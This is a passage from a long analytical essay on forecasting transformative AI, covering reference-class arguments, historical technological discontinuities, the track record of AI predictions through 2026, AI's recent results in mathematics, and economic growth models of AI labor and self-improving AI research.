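Forecasters usually combine the two views by taking a starting probability from a reference class and adjusting it for what is special about the case. Erdil and Besiroglu do this with a class that favors their opponents. They concede that computers, electricity, cars and aircraft changed how people live without noticeably speeding up economic growth, which stayed at around 2 percent per person a year in the richest economies. They call this argument "sound in general" and accept that a new technology chosen at random has only a small chance of causing explosive growth.

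Erdil and Besiroglu think AI differs from earlier technologies because it could replace labor, which is the most important input to the economy and the one that people can't increase by investing more. Companies can use higher profits to buy more machines, but not to increase the number of adults who can work. AI that does nearly everything workers do would remove this limit, and they report that explosive growth then has a substantial chance in almost every standard model of economic growth. No model gives a comparable result for cars or aircraft, so they consider the record of earlier technologies very unlikely to be the reason explosive growth doesn't happen.

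Erdil and Besiroglu's reply shows how evidence about one case can outweigh a record of many. Most boats are small, but one that carries containers is probably large. However, the reply depends on the large assumption that AI can do most or all of the tasks in the economy at low cost, and it applies much less to AI that can do only half of them. Their evidence also comes mainly from economic models, which they admit they are applying outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. They therefore put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even if AI that can do most or all tasks arrives.

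### Jumps in past technologies

A larger sample helps answer the narrower question of whether technologies improve smoothly or in jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Its researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, partly by offering rewards for suggestions. They then collected historical figures and compared each new record with the value expected from the earlier trend.

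The researchers measured jumps in years of progress. Suppose a machine's performance was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new version reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5 years, so it is 95 years ahead of the trend. They counted jumps of more than 10 years, called those of more than 100 years large, and judged whether each was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

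Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than 10 years, and 15 had a large one. In total, 63 events produced 88 jumps. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor. These ten events affected 12 of the trends, or 32 percent.

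That percentage is too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They acknowledge this and treat the figure as a loose upper limit. Large robust jumps accounted for about 14 percent of the progress in the average trend, so most progress was gradual even in this selection. Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a jump of more than ten years.

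In *Discontinuous progress in history*, a summary by one of the researchers, Grace (2020) explains how a jump can come from gradual improvement. Airplanes steadily gained speed and range, but their speed didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ship. AI could produce a similar surprise if it improved steadily at a job but was of little use until it could do the whole job unaided. Grace also found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore be an early sign of faster progress, although she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

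The size of a jump is a poor guide to its importance. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and put ship size about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but it lost money for years and never filled its holds. (It was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a trend that allows for the earlier acceleration in ship size.) Penicillin transformed medicine, but the researchers found no jump in any of the syphilis figures they examined. Eli Whitney's cotton gin is famous for transforming cotton farming, but it produced at most a moderate jump, and even that is uncertain. The survey is therefore useful evidence about whether AI's abilities will improve suddenly, but weak evidence about whether AI will disrupt society.

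### Choosing a class to suit the conclusion

AI Impacts stated how it selected its cases, so readers can allow for the bias. Arguments about AI often don't explain how their examples were chosen, which is why each side can always answer with another one. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, recommends giving up the term "outside view". Kokotajlo, who also worked on the AI Impacts survey, had once urged people to use the outside view far more, but came to think that the term's meaning had stretched too far and that it was easy to abuse. Calling a loose analogy "the outside view" makes it sound as reliable as a count of similar cases. Kokotajlo recommends naming the actual method instead, so that others can check it.

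Hindsight also biases these classes. People call an invention a general-purpose technology only after it has spread through the economy, so the class includes only successes and can't show whether a new invention will succeed. Changes of growth mode have the same problem. Estimating how often a great invention changes the growth rate would require counting all the great inventions that didn't, from writing to plastics. Dividing two changes by 120 centuries shows only how often such changes happen.

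Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, criticize the use of history more broadly in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics". Some transformationalists consider the transformation inevitable, and others only likely. Fisher and Severini trace the belief in inevitability to writers who extended a curve far beyond the evidence for it. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, predicted that progress would become a vertical line by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later extended the improvement of microchips into a law of accelerating progress that begins with the Big Bang and leads to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s.

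Fisher and Severini fault the skeptics for the same habit. The physicist Theodore Modis answers Kurzweil with S-curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then level off, as an animal population does when it runs out of food. An S-curve and an exponential look much alike at first, so past data may not show which one a trend is following. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of the population. Fisher and Severini put actual use at about 92 percent and still rising.

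They conclude that transformationalists have a "high argumentative burden". To expect human-level AI soon, one must argue that a machine can be intelligent and people could recognize that it is, that history follows much the same pattern over very long periods, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Anyone who calls the outcome inevitable must be certain of all three. They also warn that believing AI is inevitable can help make it so, because companies and governments that believe this will race to build it first.

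This is a strong objection to arguments that rely on a cosmic curve, and to calling rapid change "inevitable". It is weaker against the claim that rapid change is the default outcome, because that claim allows for interruptions and doesn't require certainty. Not every argument for rapid change needs all three conditions, either. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument depends on whether AI can replace workers, and could hold even if most other technologies stagnated. Skeptics also assume that history repeats its patterns when they infer from the history of electricity that AI will take decades to spread.

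Fisher and Severini say that science can't settle these questions. That may be true of whether a machine really understands anything, but the economic argument requires only that machines can do the work, which people can test. By 2026 AI had solved open problems in physics, and objections about the nature of intelligence had little bearing on whether it could.

### What AI would have to do to belong

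The rise of farming and industry shows that the pace of history can change permanently and by a large factor. But the table of estimates shows that these two cases can't support a particular probability of another such change this century. Deciding whether AI belongs with them requires evidence about AI itself.

The comparison with a change of growth mode depends mainly on whether AI can do most kinds of work, including research, and whether spending more money reliably produces more of that work. If companies keep finding that people must finish the job, or that they must first reorganize around AI, then AI is more like electricity. The comparison with a new species requires evidence that AI systems pursue goals of their own and can act on them without human help. The amount investors have spent and the age of the underlying ideas don't establish any of this.

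The right comparison class can also change as a technology develops. In 1750, almost four decades after Newcomen built his engine, the steam engine was still used mainly to pump water out of coal mines. A careful observer would have compared it with other pumps, and that comparison would have worked well for several more decades.

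## Expecting little change, and how that rule has done with AI

A forecaster who can't decide what to compare AI with can simply expect things to stay roughly as they are. People often put this rule as "nothing ever happens", a saying that Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the example of the steam engine. The rule requires no knowledge of the subject, and on most questions it is hard to find a more accurate one.

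### A rule that is right 99 years in 100

Scott Alexander examines rules of this kind in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten. He describes a security guard who has learned to assume that every noise in the night is the wind, and a futurist who denies every predicted upheaval, from flying cars to cryptocurrency, and ends up with a better record than all his colleagues. Alexander objects that a rock with the answer carved on it could do either job. A shop hires a guard for the one night when the noise is a robber, and on that night the rule fails. In *Rock is Strong*, a reply to the essay, Mowshowitz still finds it easy to see why everybody wants such a rock.

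Ordinary measures of accuracy favor always predicting no change. Suppose a volcano erupts once in a hundred years, and each year three people state the chance that it will erupt that year. The first always says zero, and the second always says 1 percent. The third studies the lava and says 50 percent in five of the years, including the year of the eruption, and zero in the other 95. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with an eruption counted as 1 and a quiet year as 0, so lower is better.

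| Forecaster | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | (99 × 0² + 1²) / 100 | 0.0100 |
| Always 1% | (99 × 0.01² + 0.99²) / 100 | 0.0099 |
| Studies the lava | (4 × 0.5² + 0.5²) / 100 | 0.0125 |

The person who studied the volcano has the worst score, although nobody else gave any warning. Suppose that evacuating the island costs $1 million and that an eruption without an evacuation costs $50 million. Islanders who listen to either of the first two never leave, and lose $50 million. Those who leave whenever the third gives 50 percent evacuate five times and lose $5 million. (Another common score uses the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. It ranks the third person first, and the first gets an infinitely bad score for ruling out something that occurred.)

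Alexander also thinks such rules make people too confident. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that the volcano is quiet may hear several experts agree and become 99.999 percent sure. Bayes's theorem justifies that increase only if the experts' agreement is about a hundred times as likely when the volcano is quiet as when it is about to erupt. But experts who secretly follow such a rule would say the volcano is quiet in either case, so their agreement is not evidence.

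Any particular alarm may still be false. At the costs above, heeding alarms is worthwhile only if there are fewer than fifty for each eruption. Whether to heed alarms about AI therefore depends partly on how many are false and how much it costs to act on one.

### Forecasts of rapid change that failed or ran early

There have been plenty of false alarms. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not exist by 2000, and Yudkowsky's singularity did not arrive by 2021. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers twelve prominent predictions. Five had come due by August, and four of those had failed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would write 90 percent of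 code that year, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only success was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

One in five is a poor record, but the tracker is designed to collect the loudest predictions, and few people loudly predict that little will change. Some of the failed predictions were also more premature than baseless. Amodei's figure, for example, has since come true at the software companies Narayanan describes.

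The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), reviewing their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, and later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, a year of the scenario's progress takes about eighteen and a half months. The final stretch from automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the scenario, would then last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before counting AI's own help with research, they expect somewhat slower progress than that, because computing power and staff will grow more slowly. An error of this kind moves the date by a year or two, while Good's machine is already 26 years late.

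### Forecasts that expected too little

Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. His forecast runs to 2040 and can't be called wrong yet, but as of late 2026, several prominent researchers would be surprised if human-level AI took that long. Similar forecasts with earlier deadlines were clearly wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament whose 169 participants included experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting political and world events). Four of the questions that have come due were about AI: three on test scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and one on Olympiad gold. On average, the superforecasters had given what happened a 9.7 percent chance, and the experts 24.6 percent.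 AI systems reached the gold medal standard in July 2025, and the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of that happening by then, and the experts 8.6 percent.

However, the tournament's results across all 38 questions that have come due are some of the best support for the status quo rule. Individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat a simple formula that assumed no change. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't occur, and the forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. The superforecasters' median estimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

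Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. A person can follow the status quo rule by assuming either that a quantity will stay where it is or that it will keep changing as it has been. Both assumptions give the same forecast for a quiet volcano, but for AI test scores, which were already climbing, the first implies a standstill and the second implies rapid progress. Much of the disagreement about whether AI has refuted "nothing ever happens" comes from people using different versions of the rule.

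Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts in October, including some of Todd's own. Many came from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its core as 339 experts who make new forecasts every month; superforecasters and members of the public answer as well. Todd's main comparisons are these:

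| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
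| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, surveyed in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, so the typical forecaster missed by even more on the first two questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that only a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60 percent on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. Overall, Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders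 were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

Todd gives two reasons for the errors. The first is that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the slower trend and the faster one. The faster trend continued. The second is that Todd read the scores on the wrong scale. When a score is low, going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as 10 to 20, because both are doublings. If a score has just risen from 2 to 4 percent, adding two points per period gives 10 percent after three more periods, while doubling each period gives 32 percent.

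Several of the misses in the table may reflect the same mistake, because when models improve faster than expected, scores in mathematics and programming rise together, and revenue probably does too. Todd also made one forecast that may prove too high, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2026.

People who already expected rapid progress forecast AI's test scores more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom thought machines would do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62 percent against 82) and too high for a programming test (88 against 80.9). Even this group expected only $16 billion in combined annualized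 revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, about half of the actual $30.4 billion.

The results on these short-term questions don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the 2025 test scores about as well as those who expected them sooner. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous people thought AI and other threats would be by 2100.

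### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest test, because skeptics had named it in advance. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even the most skeptical academic computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI solved major problems in mathematics, perhaps even the Millennium Prize problems. These are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize.

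In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), few mathematicians had expected this so soon, though Olympiad problems, unlike research problems, are puzzles with known answers. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians gave AI about a week to solve ten research problems. No language model came close to solving them all, and Scientific American concluded that AI "is not about to replace mathematicians".

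Seven months later, an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Patel reports the system took 88 hours. According to a summary by Bazir, the expert panel had given AI a 20 percent chance of solving such a problem, or significantly helping to, by 2030. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted such results in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

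On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of papers with results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the problems were solved fully and another 27 percent in special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for new mathematics, and they estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collects mathematicians' responses from the following days, including one from Tim Santens, who had thought that one of the results was "complete science fiction".

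On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four.

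The status quo rule would have done very well on that list until this year. If people resolved at most 31 of the problems in those 34 years, a forecast each January that a particular problem would stay open that year would have been right about 99 percent of the time. In the second half of 2026, the same forecast failed for about a third of the list.

Some observers think these results exaggerate what AI can do. Patel says that AI's progress has leaned toward the parts of mathematics that are easy to check, such as finding counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim. The counts give this little support. Only 21 percent of the October results were counterexamples, and djbinder finds that counterexamples make up about a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Patel also quotes a better objection from the philosopher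 Toby Ord, that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

Aaronson complains that skeptics keep replacing each test that AI passes with a harder one. People can protect "nothing ever happens" from any evidence by deciding afterwards that what happened doesn't count. But changing the test is sometimes reasonable. If AI can solve a Millennium Prize problem and still can't run a small business, the problem was a worse test of general ability than people assumed. A skeptic who changes the test should say in advance what result would settle the question.

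### What forecasters expect at the end of 2026

Patel changed his mind about superintelligence in about three months, in large part because of mathematics. He remembers that in 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. He now expects them to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 plausible. Christiano, who has long argued for a gradual takeoff, also expects drastic change soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows AI down.

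Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviews Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will improve itself so fast that it surpasses every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Erdil is no longer a skeptic in the ordinary sense, since he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on a major online store and control robots that fold laundry about as fast as people do. Both think even Erdil's lower probability is high enough that governments need a plan.

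The expert panel is more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times what the people cost. The typical expert sees an 80 percent chance of AGI this century, so the overall chance is about 40 percent by 2050 and 20 percent by 2039. The experts would therefore be mildly surprised by AGI before 2040, much as Chalmers would have been in 2010, although he set a lower bar, the intelligence of an average human.

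The experts gave these answers between April 20 and May 11, before most of the year's mathematical results. Part of the survey was out of date before it closed. The median expert expected AI to handle 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

### Surprising abilities, unsurprising economies

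The forecasters' underestimates are evidence mainly for the fourth premise of the case for rapid change, that AI will reach human ability and pass it. If AI were about to level off well below human experts, results like those in mathematics would be very unlikely. The evidence is weaker for work that nobody can check quickly. Patel himself distinguishes between the two kinds of work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026) discusses a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel replies that he has argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities, and he calls it "totally wrong" to think GPT-6 could automate all office work.

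The underestimates are much weaker evidence about how fast society will change, because many of the same forecasters have been right about that so far. Todd and most of the others expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 percent did. So people don't always underestimate AI, and it would be a mistake to revise every forecast upward by the same amount. Revenue is a partial exception, because companies and consumers have paid for AI sooner than almost anyone expected.

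In mathematics, too, AI's abilities can advance far ahead of their practical effects. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects some uses to follow once people or AI models understand and apply the new ideas, but he doesn't say when.

The panel's view of AI's effect on society has changed less than AI's test scores would suggest. On the panel's scale, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is agriculture and level 10 is the rise of humans. In mid-2025, the experts on average expected AI's impact to reach 7.86 by 2040. Nine months later the average was 8.06, and they gave a 35 percent chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10.

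## Why AI could change things faster than earlier technologies

AI's effect on the economy has so far lagged well behind its abilities, as the electric motor's did for about three decades. People who expect AI to change the economy faster usually argue that, unlike a motor, it could serve as labor that companies buy in any quantity they can afford, and it could do the research that produces better AI. Either would support the third premise of the argument for rapid change, that AI would take effect faster than earlier disruptive technologies did.

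### Labor that companies can buy

Economists often write a country's output as

*Y* = *A* · *K*ᵃ · *L*¹⁻ᵃ

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labor, and *A* is the level of technology, meaning how much people can produce with given amounts of capital and labor. In rich economies capital's exponent, *a*, is about 0.3, which makes labor's exponent 0.7. If a country doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, output is multiplied by 2^0.3, a rise of only 23 percent.

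Suppose a country produces 100 units a year with capital worth 300, and invests 20 of those units. If nothing wears out, its capital grows by 6.7 percent that year. Once capital has doubled to 600, output is 123 and investment is about 25, so capital grows by only 4.1 percent. After another doubling, it grows by 2.5 percent. Buying more machines therefore can't sustain growth without better technology or more workers.

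If companies could buy AI workers as well as machines, they could double both and so double output. Investment would then grow as fast as the stock of machines and workers, so growth would no longer fade, even if technology never improved again.

The speed of that growth depends on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu fit the equation to the American economy of 2019, which had about $20 trillion of output, $70 trillion of capital and 180 million workers. They assume that an AI as productive as the average American worker costs $15,000. The economy then grows fastest if 70 percent of investment goes to AI workers and 30 percent to machines. Out of $1 million, $700,000 buys about 47 AI workers and $300,000 buys their equipment, and together these produce about $1.5 million a year. If the owners reinvest a fifth of that, as Western countries have often done, they add $300,000, and their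 original investment grows by 30 percent to $1.3 million by the start of the next year.

The $15,000 cost of an AI worker is based on 2023 computer chip prices and an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. It covers only about one year of computing. Erdil and Besiroglu assume a chip will run for three years, and chips and power for that long would have cost nearly $40,000. At the rate of price decline they report, that would have fallen to about $15,000 by now. They also mention an estimate for the brain that is ten times as high, which would raise the cost of an AI worker to $150,000 and lower growth to about 6 percent. The calculation leaves out robots. An industrial robot costs around $100,000, and buying one for every AI worker would lower growth to about 7 percent.

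The calculation also relies on a large extrapolation. Each AI worker gets about $6,400 worth of equipment, compared with almost $390,000 for the average American worker in these figures, yet the equation implies that the AI would produce 29 percent as much. That is believable for an AI that writes software, but much less so for one that builds houses. The result is decent evidence that cheap AI workers would speed up growth, but a poor guide to how fast the economy would grow.

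Hanson had reached a similar conclusion in 2001. In his model, AI is expensive at first and does only the jobs where it has the greatest advantage, then gradually takes over most of the others. Economic growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to roughly the rate at which computing power improves, which he put at 40 percent.

So far technology has stood still in these examples. If some of the output also pays for research, growth can accelerate, and Erdil and Besiroglu show that it does so when

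*r* + *d* > 1

In this condition, *d* is the combined exponent of all the inputs that output can buy. The return to research, *r*, is the number of times technology doubles when research input doubles. For the American economy *r* is about 0.32, so doubling research raises technology by about a quarter. If output can buy machines but not workers, *d* is 0.3 and *d* + *r* is 0.62, so growth fades unless the population keeps growing. If output can buy workers too, *d* is close to 1 and *d* + *r* is about 1.3. Growth then becomes superexponential, as in Kremer's theory of the distant past, but with AI workers replacing a growing population.

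The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticizes this kind of model for its "knife edge", where a slight change in one number turns fading growth into infinite output. It also predicts that *r* would fall toward zero as AI researchers used up the easier discoveries. The first criticism fits simpler models better than this one, because 1.3 is not very close to 1. The condition would still hold if inputs in fixed supply, such as land, had a combined exponent of up to 0.32.

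The second criticism partly counts the same problem twice. Both sides rely on an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth steady. The figure of 0.32 already includes that growing difficulty. For *r* to fall toward zero, discoveries would have to get harder even faster than they have so far, which is possible but would need separate evidence. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, since the Foundation for American Innovation expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, and mainly doubts that growth could stay at 30 percent a year.

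### One slow task can hold up the rest

All of this assumes that AI can do nearly every job. Any tasks that still need people can become a bottleneck for the whole economy. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a growth model around this possibility in 2018, using an idea from the economist William Baumol. When machines make something very cheaply, people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on whatever remains expensive. In the United States, televisions have become cheaper while health care and child care have become more expensive. In the model, growth can remain ordinary even if machines take over almost everything. Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In a passage that the Foundation for American Innovation quotes, he writes that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

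How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because extra left shoes are no use to anyone who has run out of right ones. With an elasticity of one half, output follows a simple rule:

1/*Y* = *p*/*x* + (1 − *p*)/*y*

Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of all tasks. The amount of work that goes into each of those tasks is *x*, and the amount that goes into each remaining task is *y*. Total output *Y* is given by 1/*Y* = *p*/*x* + (1 − *p*)/*y*. Both *x* and *y* start at 1, so *Y* does too. If AI takes over half of all tasks and can do an unlimited amount of each, while *y* stays at 1, then *p*/*x* falls to zero and 1/*Y* is 0.5, so output only doubles. If AI takes over nine tenths of tasks, 1/*Y* is 0.1 and output rises tenfold.

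These figures are for the case where the replaced workers sit idle. If AI does half of all tasks and those workers move to the other half, each remaining task gets twice as much labor. Then *y* is 2, 1/*Y* is 0.25, and output rises fourfold. With nine tenths of tasks automated, *y* is 10 and output rises a hundredfold.

| Share of tasks that AI does without limit | Output if replaced workers sit idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
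|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Unlimited AI work would add little to output beyond what a large but finite increase would. If AI multiplied the work done on half of all tasks by ten, and no workers moved to other tasks, output would still rise to 1.8 times its original level. The share of tasks automated and the time automation takes matter far more. A fourfold rise in output over twenty years is growth of about 7 percent a year, while a hundredfold rise over the same period is about 26 percent.

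Bottlenecks also delay most of the growth until automation is nearly complete. Suppose that AI takes over 1 percent of today's tasks every year and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Output grows by 2 percent in the first year, about 4 percent in the fifty-first and 11 percent in the eighty-first. Growth passes 30 percent only when about 8 percent of the tasks are left. Erdil and Besiroglu use a graph to make the same point, that automating the last tasks adds the most value because nothing else is then holding output back. An economy on its way to explosive growth could therefore look ordinary for a long time.

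Nobody knows the right elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates for capital and labor in the United States, which run from 0.45 to 0.87, but how easily machines replace factory workers may be a poor guide to how well extra software makes up for a shortage of surgeons. AI that did three quarters of all tasks would raise output sixteenfold with an elasticity of one half, but eightfold with an elasticity of one third.

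Some tasks may stay human because customers prefer people. Machines can already pour coffee, yet the Foundation for American Innovation notes that baristas in Washington earn $17.47 an hour plus tips, several times the average wage in India, because customers with high incomes pay for human service. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on a human for 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks. Even at 10 percent, output could rise a hundredfold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. Customers' preference for people is therefore a strong objection to predicting an explosion from AI that can do half of all work, but a weak one if AI will do nearly all of it.

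Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation and the argument that earlier inventions didn't speed up growth. They give five of these a 10 to 33 percent chance of preventing explosive growth, and the other four a 1 to 10 percent chance. If the objections were independent, and each of the five had a 20 percent chance and each of the four a 5 percent chance, the chance that none succeeds would be about 27 percent. Their own estimate is higher, at about even odds, because the objections overlap. Several, for instance, work only if the elasticity is low.

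### AI that designs better AI

Manufactured labor would transform the economy only once AI could do most jobs. A shorter route requires AI to be good at only one job, AI research. In 1965, I. J. Good called the first machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity "the last invention that man need ever make". He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than people. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still.

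Chalmers's amplification premise is that once there is AI more intelligent than any human, AI far beyond the human level will follow. He argues that if people can build an AI somewhat more intelligent than themselves, that AI can design a better AI than people can, and should be able to improve on itself by at least the same factor. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

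The argument relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10 percent improvement instead allowed only a 5 percent improvement in the next generation, then 2.5 percent in the one after, and so on, the total improvement would never exceed about 21 percent.

Chalmers calls such diminishing returns a structural obstacle, and probably the most serious one. The others are that intelligence may have an upper limit close to the human level, and that people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. He considers both unlikely. His answer to diminishing returns is that small differences in ability can have enormous results. His example is Alan Turing, who was not so different from the average person but designed a computer, while the average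 person designed nothing of importance. The example shows how much a little extra ability can achieve in a new field. It is weaker evidence about what the fiftieth generation of designers could achieve, after earlier generations have made the easier discoveries.

Chalmers also describes a possible "correlation obstacle", in which AI keeps getting better at programming, and so at building better programmers, without improving much at science, politics or war. He thinks enough abilities would improve together to make an intelligence explosion interesting, but he leaves the extent open.

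### How much each improvement has to yield

The proportionality thesis is hard to test because there is no agreed scale for machine intelligence. Economists instead try to measure the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI does with a given amount of computing. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The question is whether doubling the research input in this way makes efficiency more than double again.

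This is the condition *r* + *d* > 1 again. With the number of chips fixed, output can't be used to buy more inputs, so *d* is zero and *r* alone must exceed 1. The next table assumes that the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, and it counts research input as the total work done so far. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| Return to research (*r*) | Second doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
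|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 20 months |

Progress continues in every row, but it accelerates only when *r* is above 1. Raising *r* from 0.8 to 1.2 shortens the time for a thousandfold improvement from twelve years to three.

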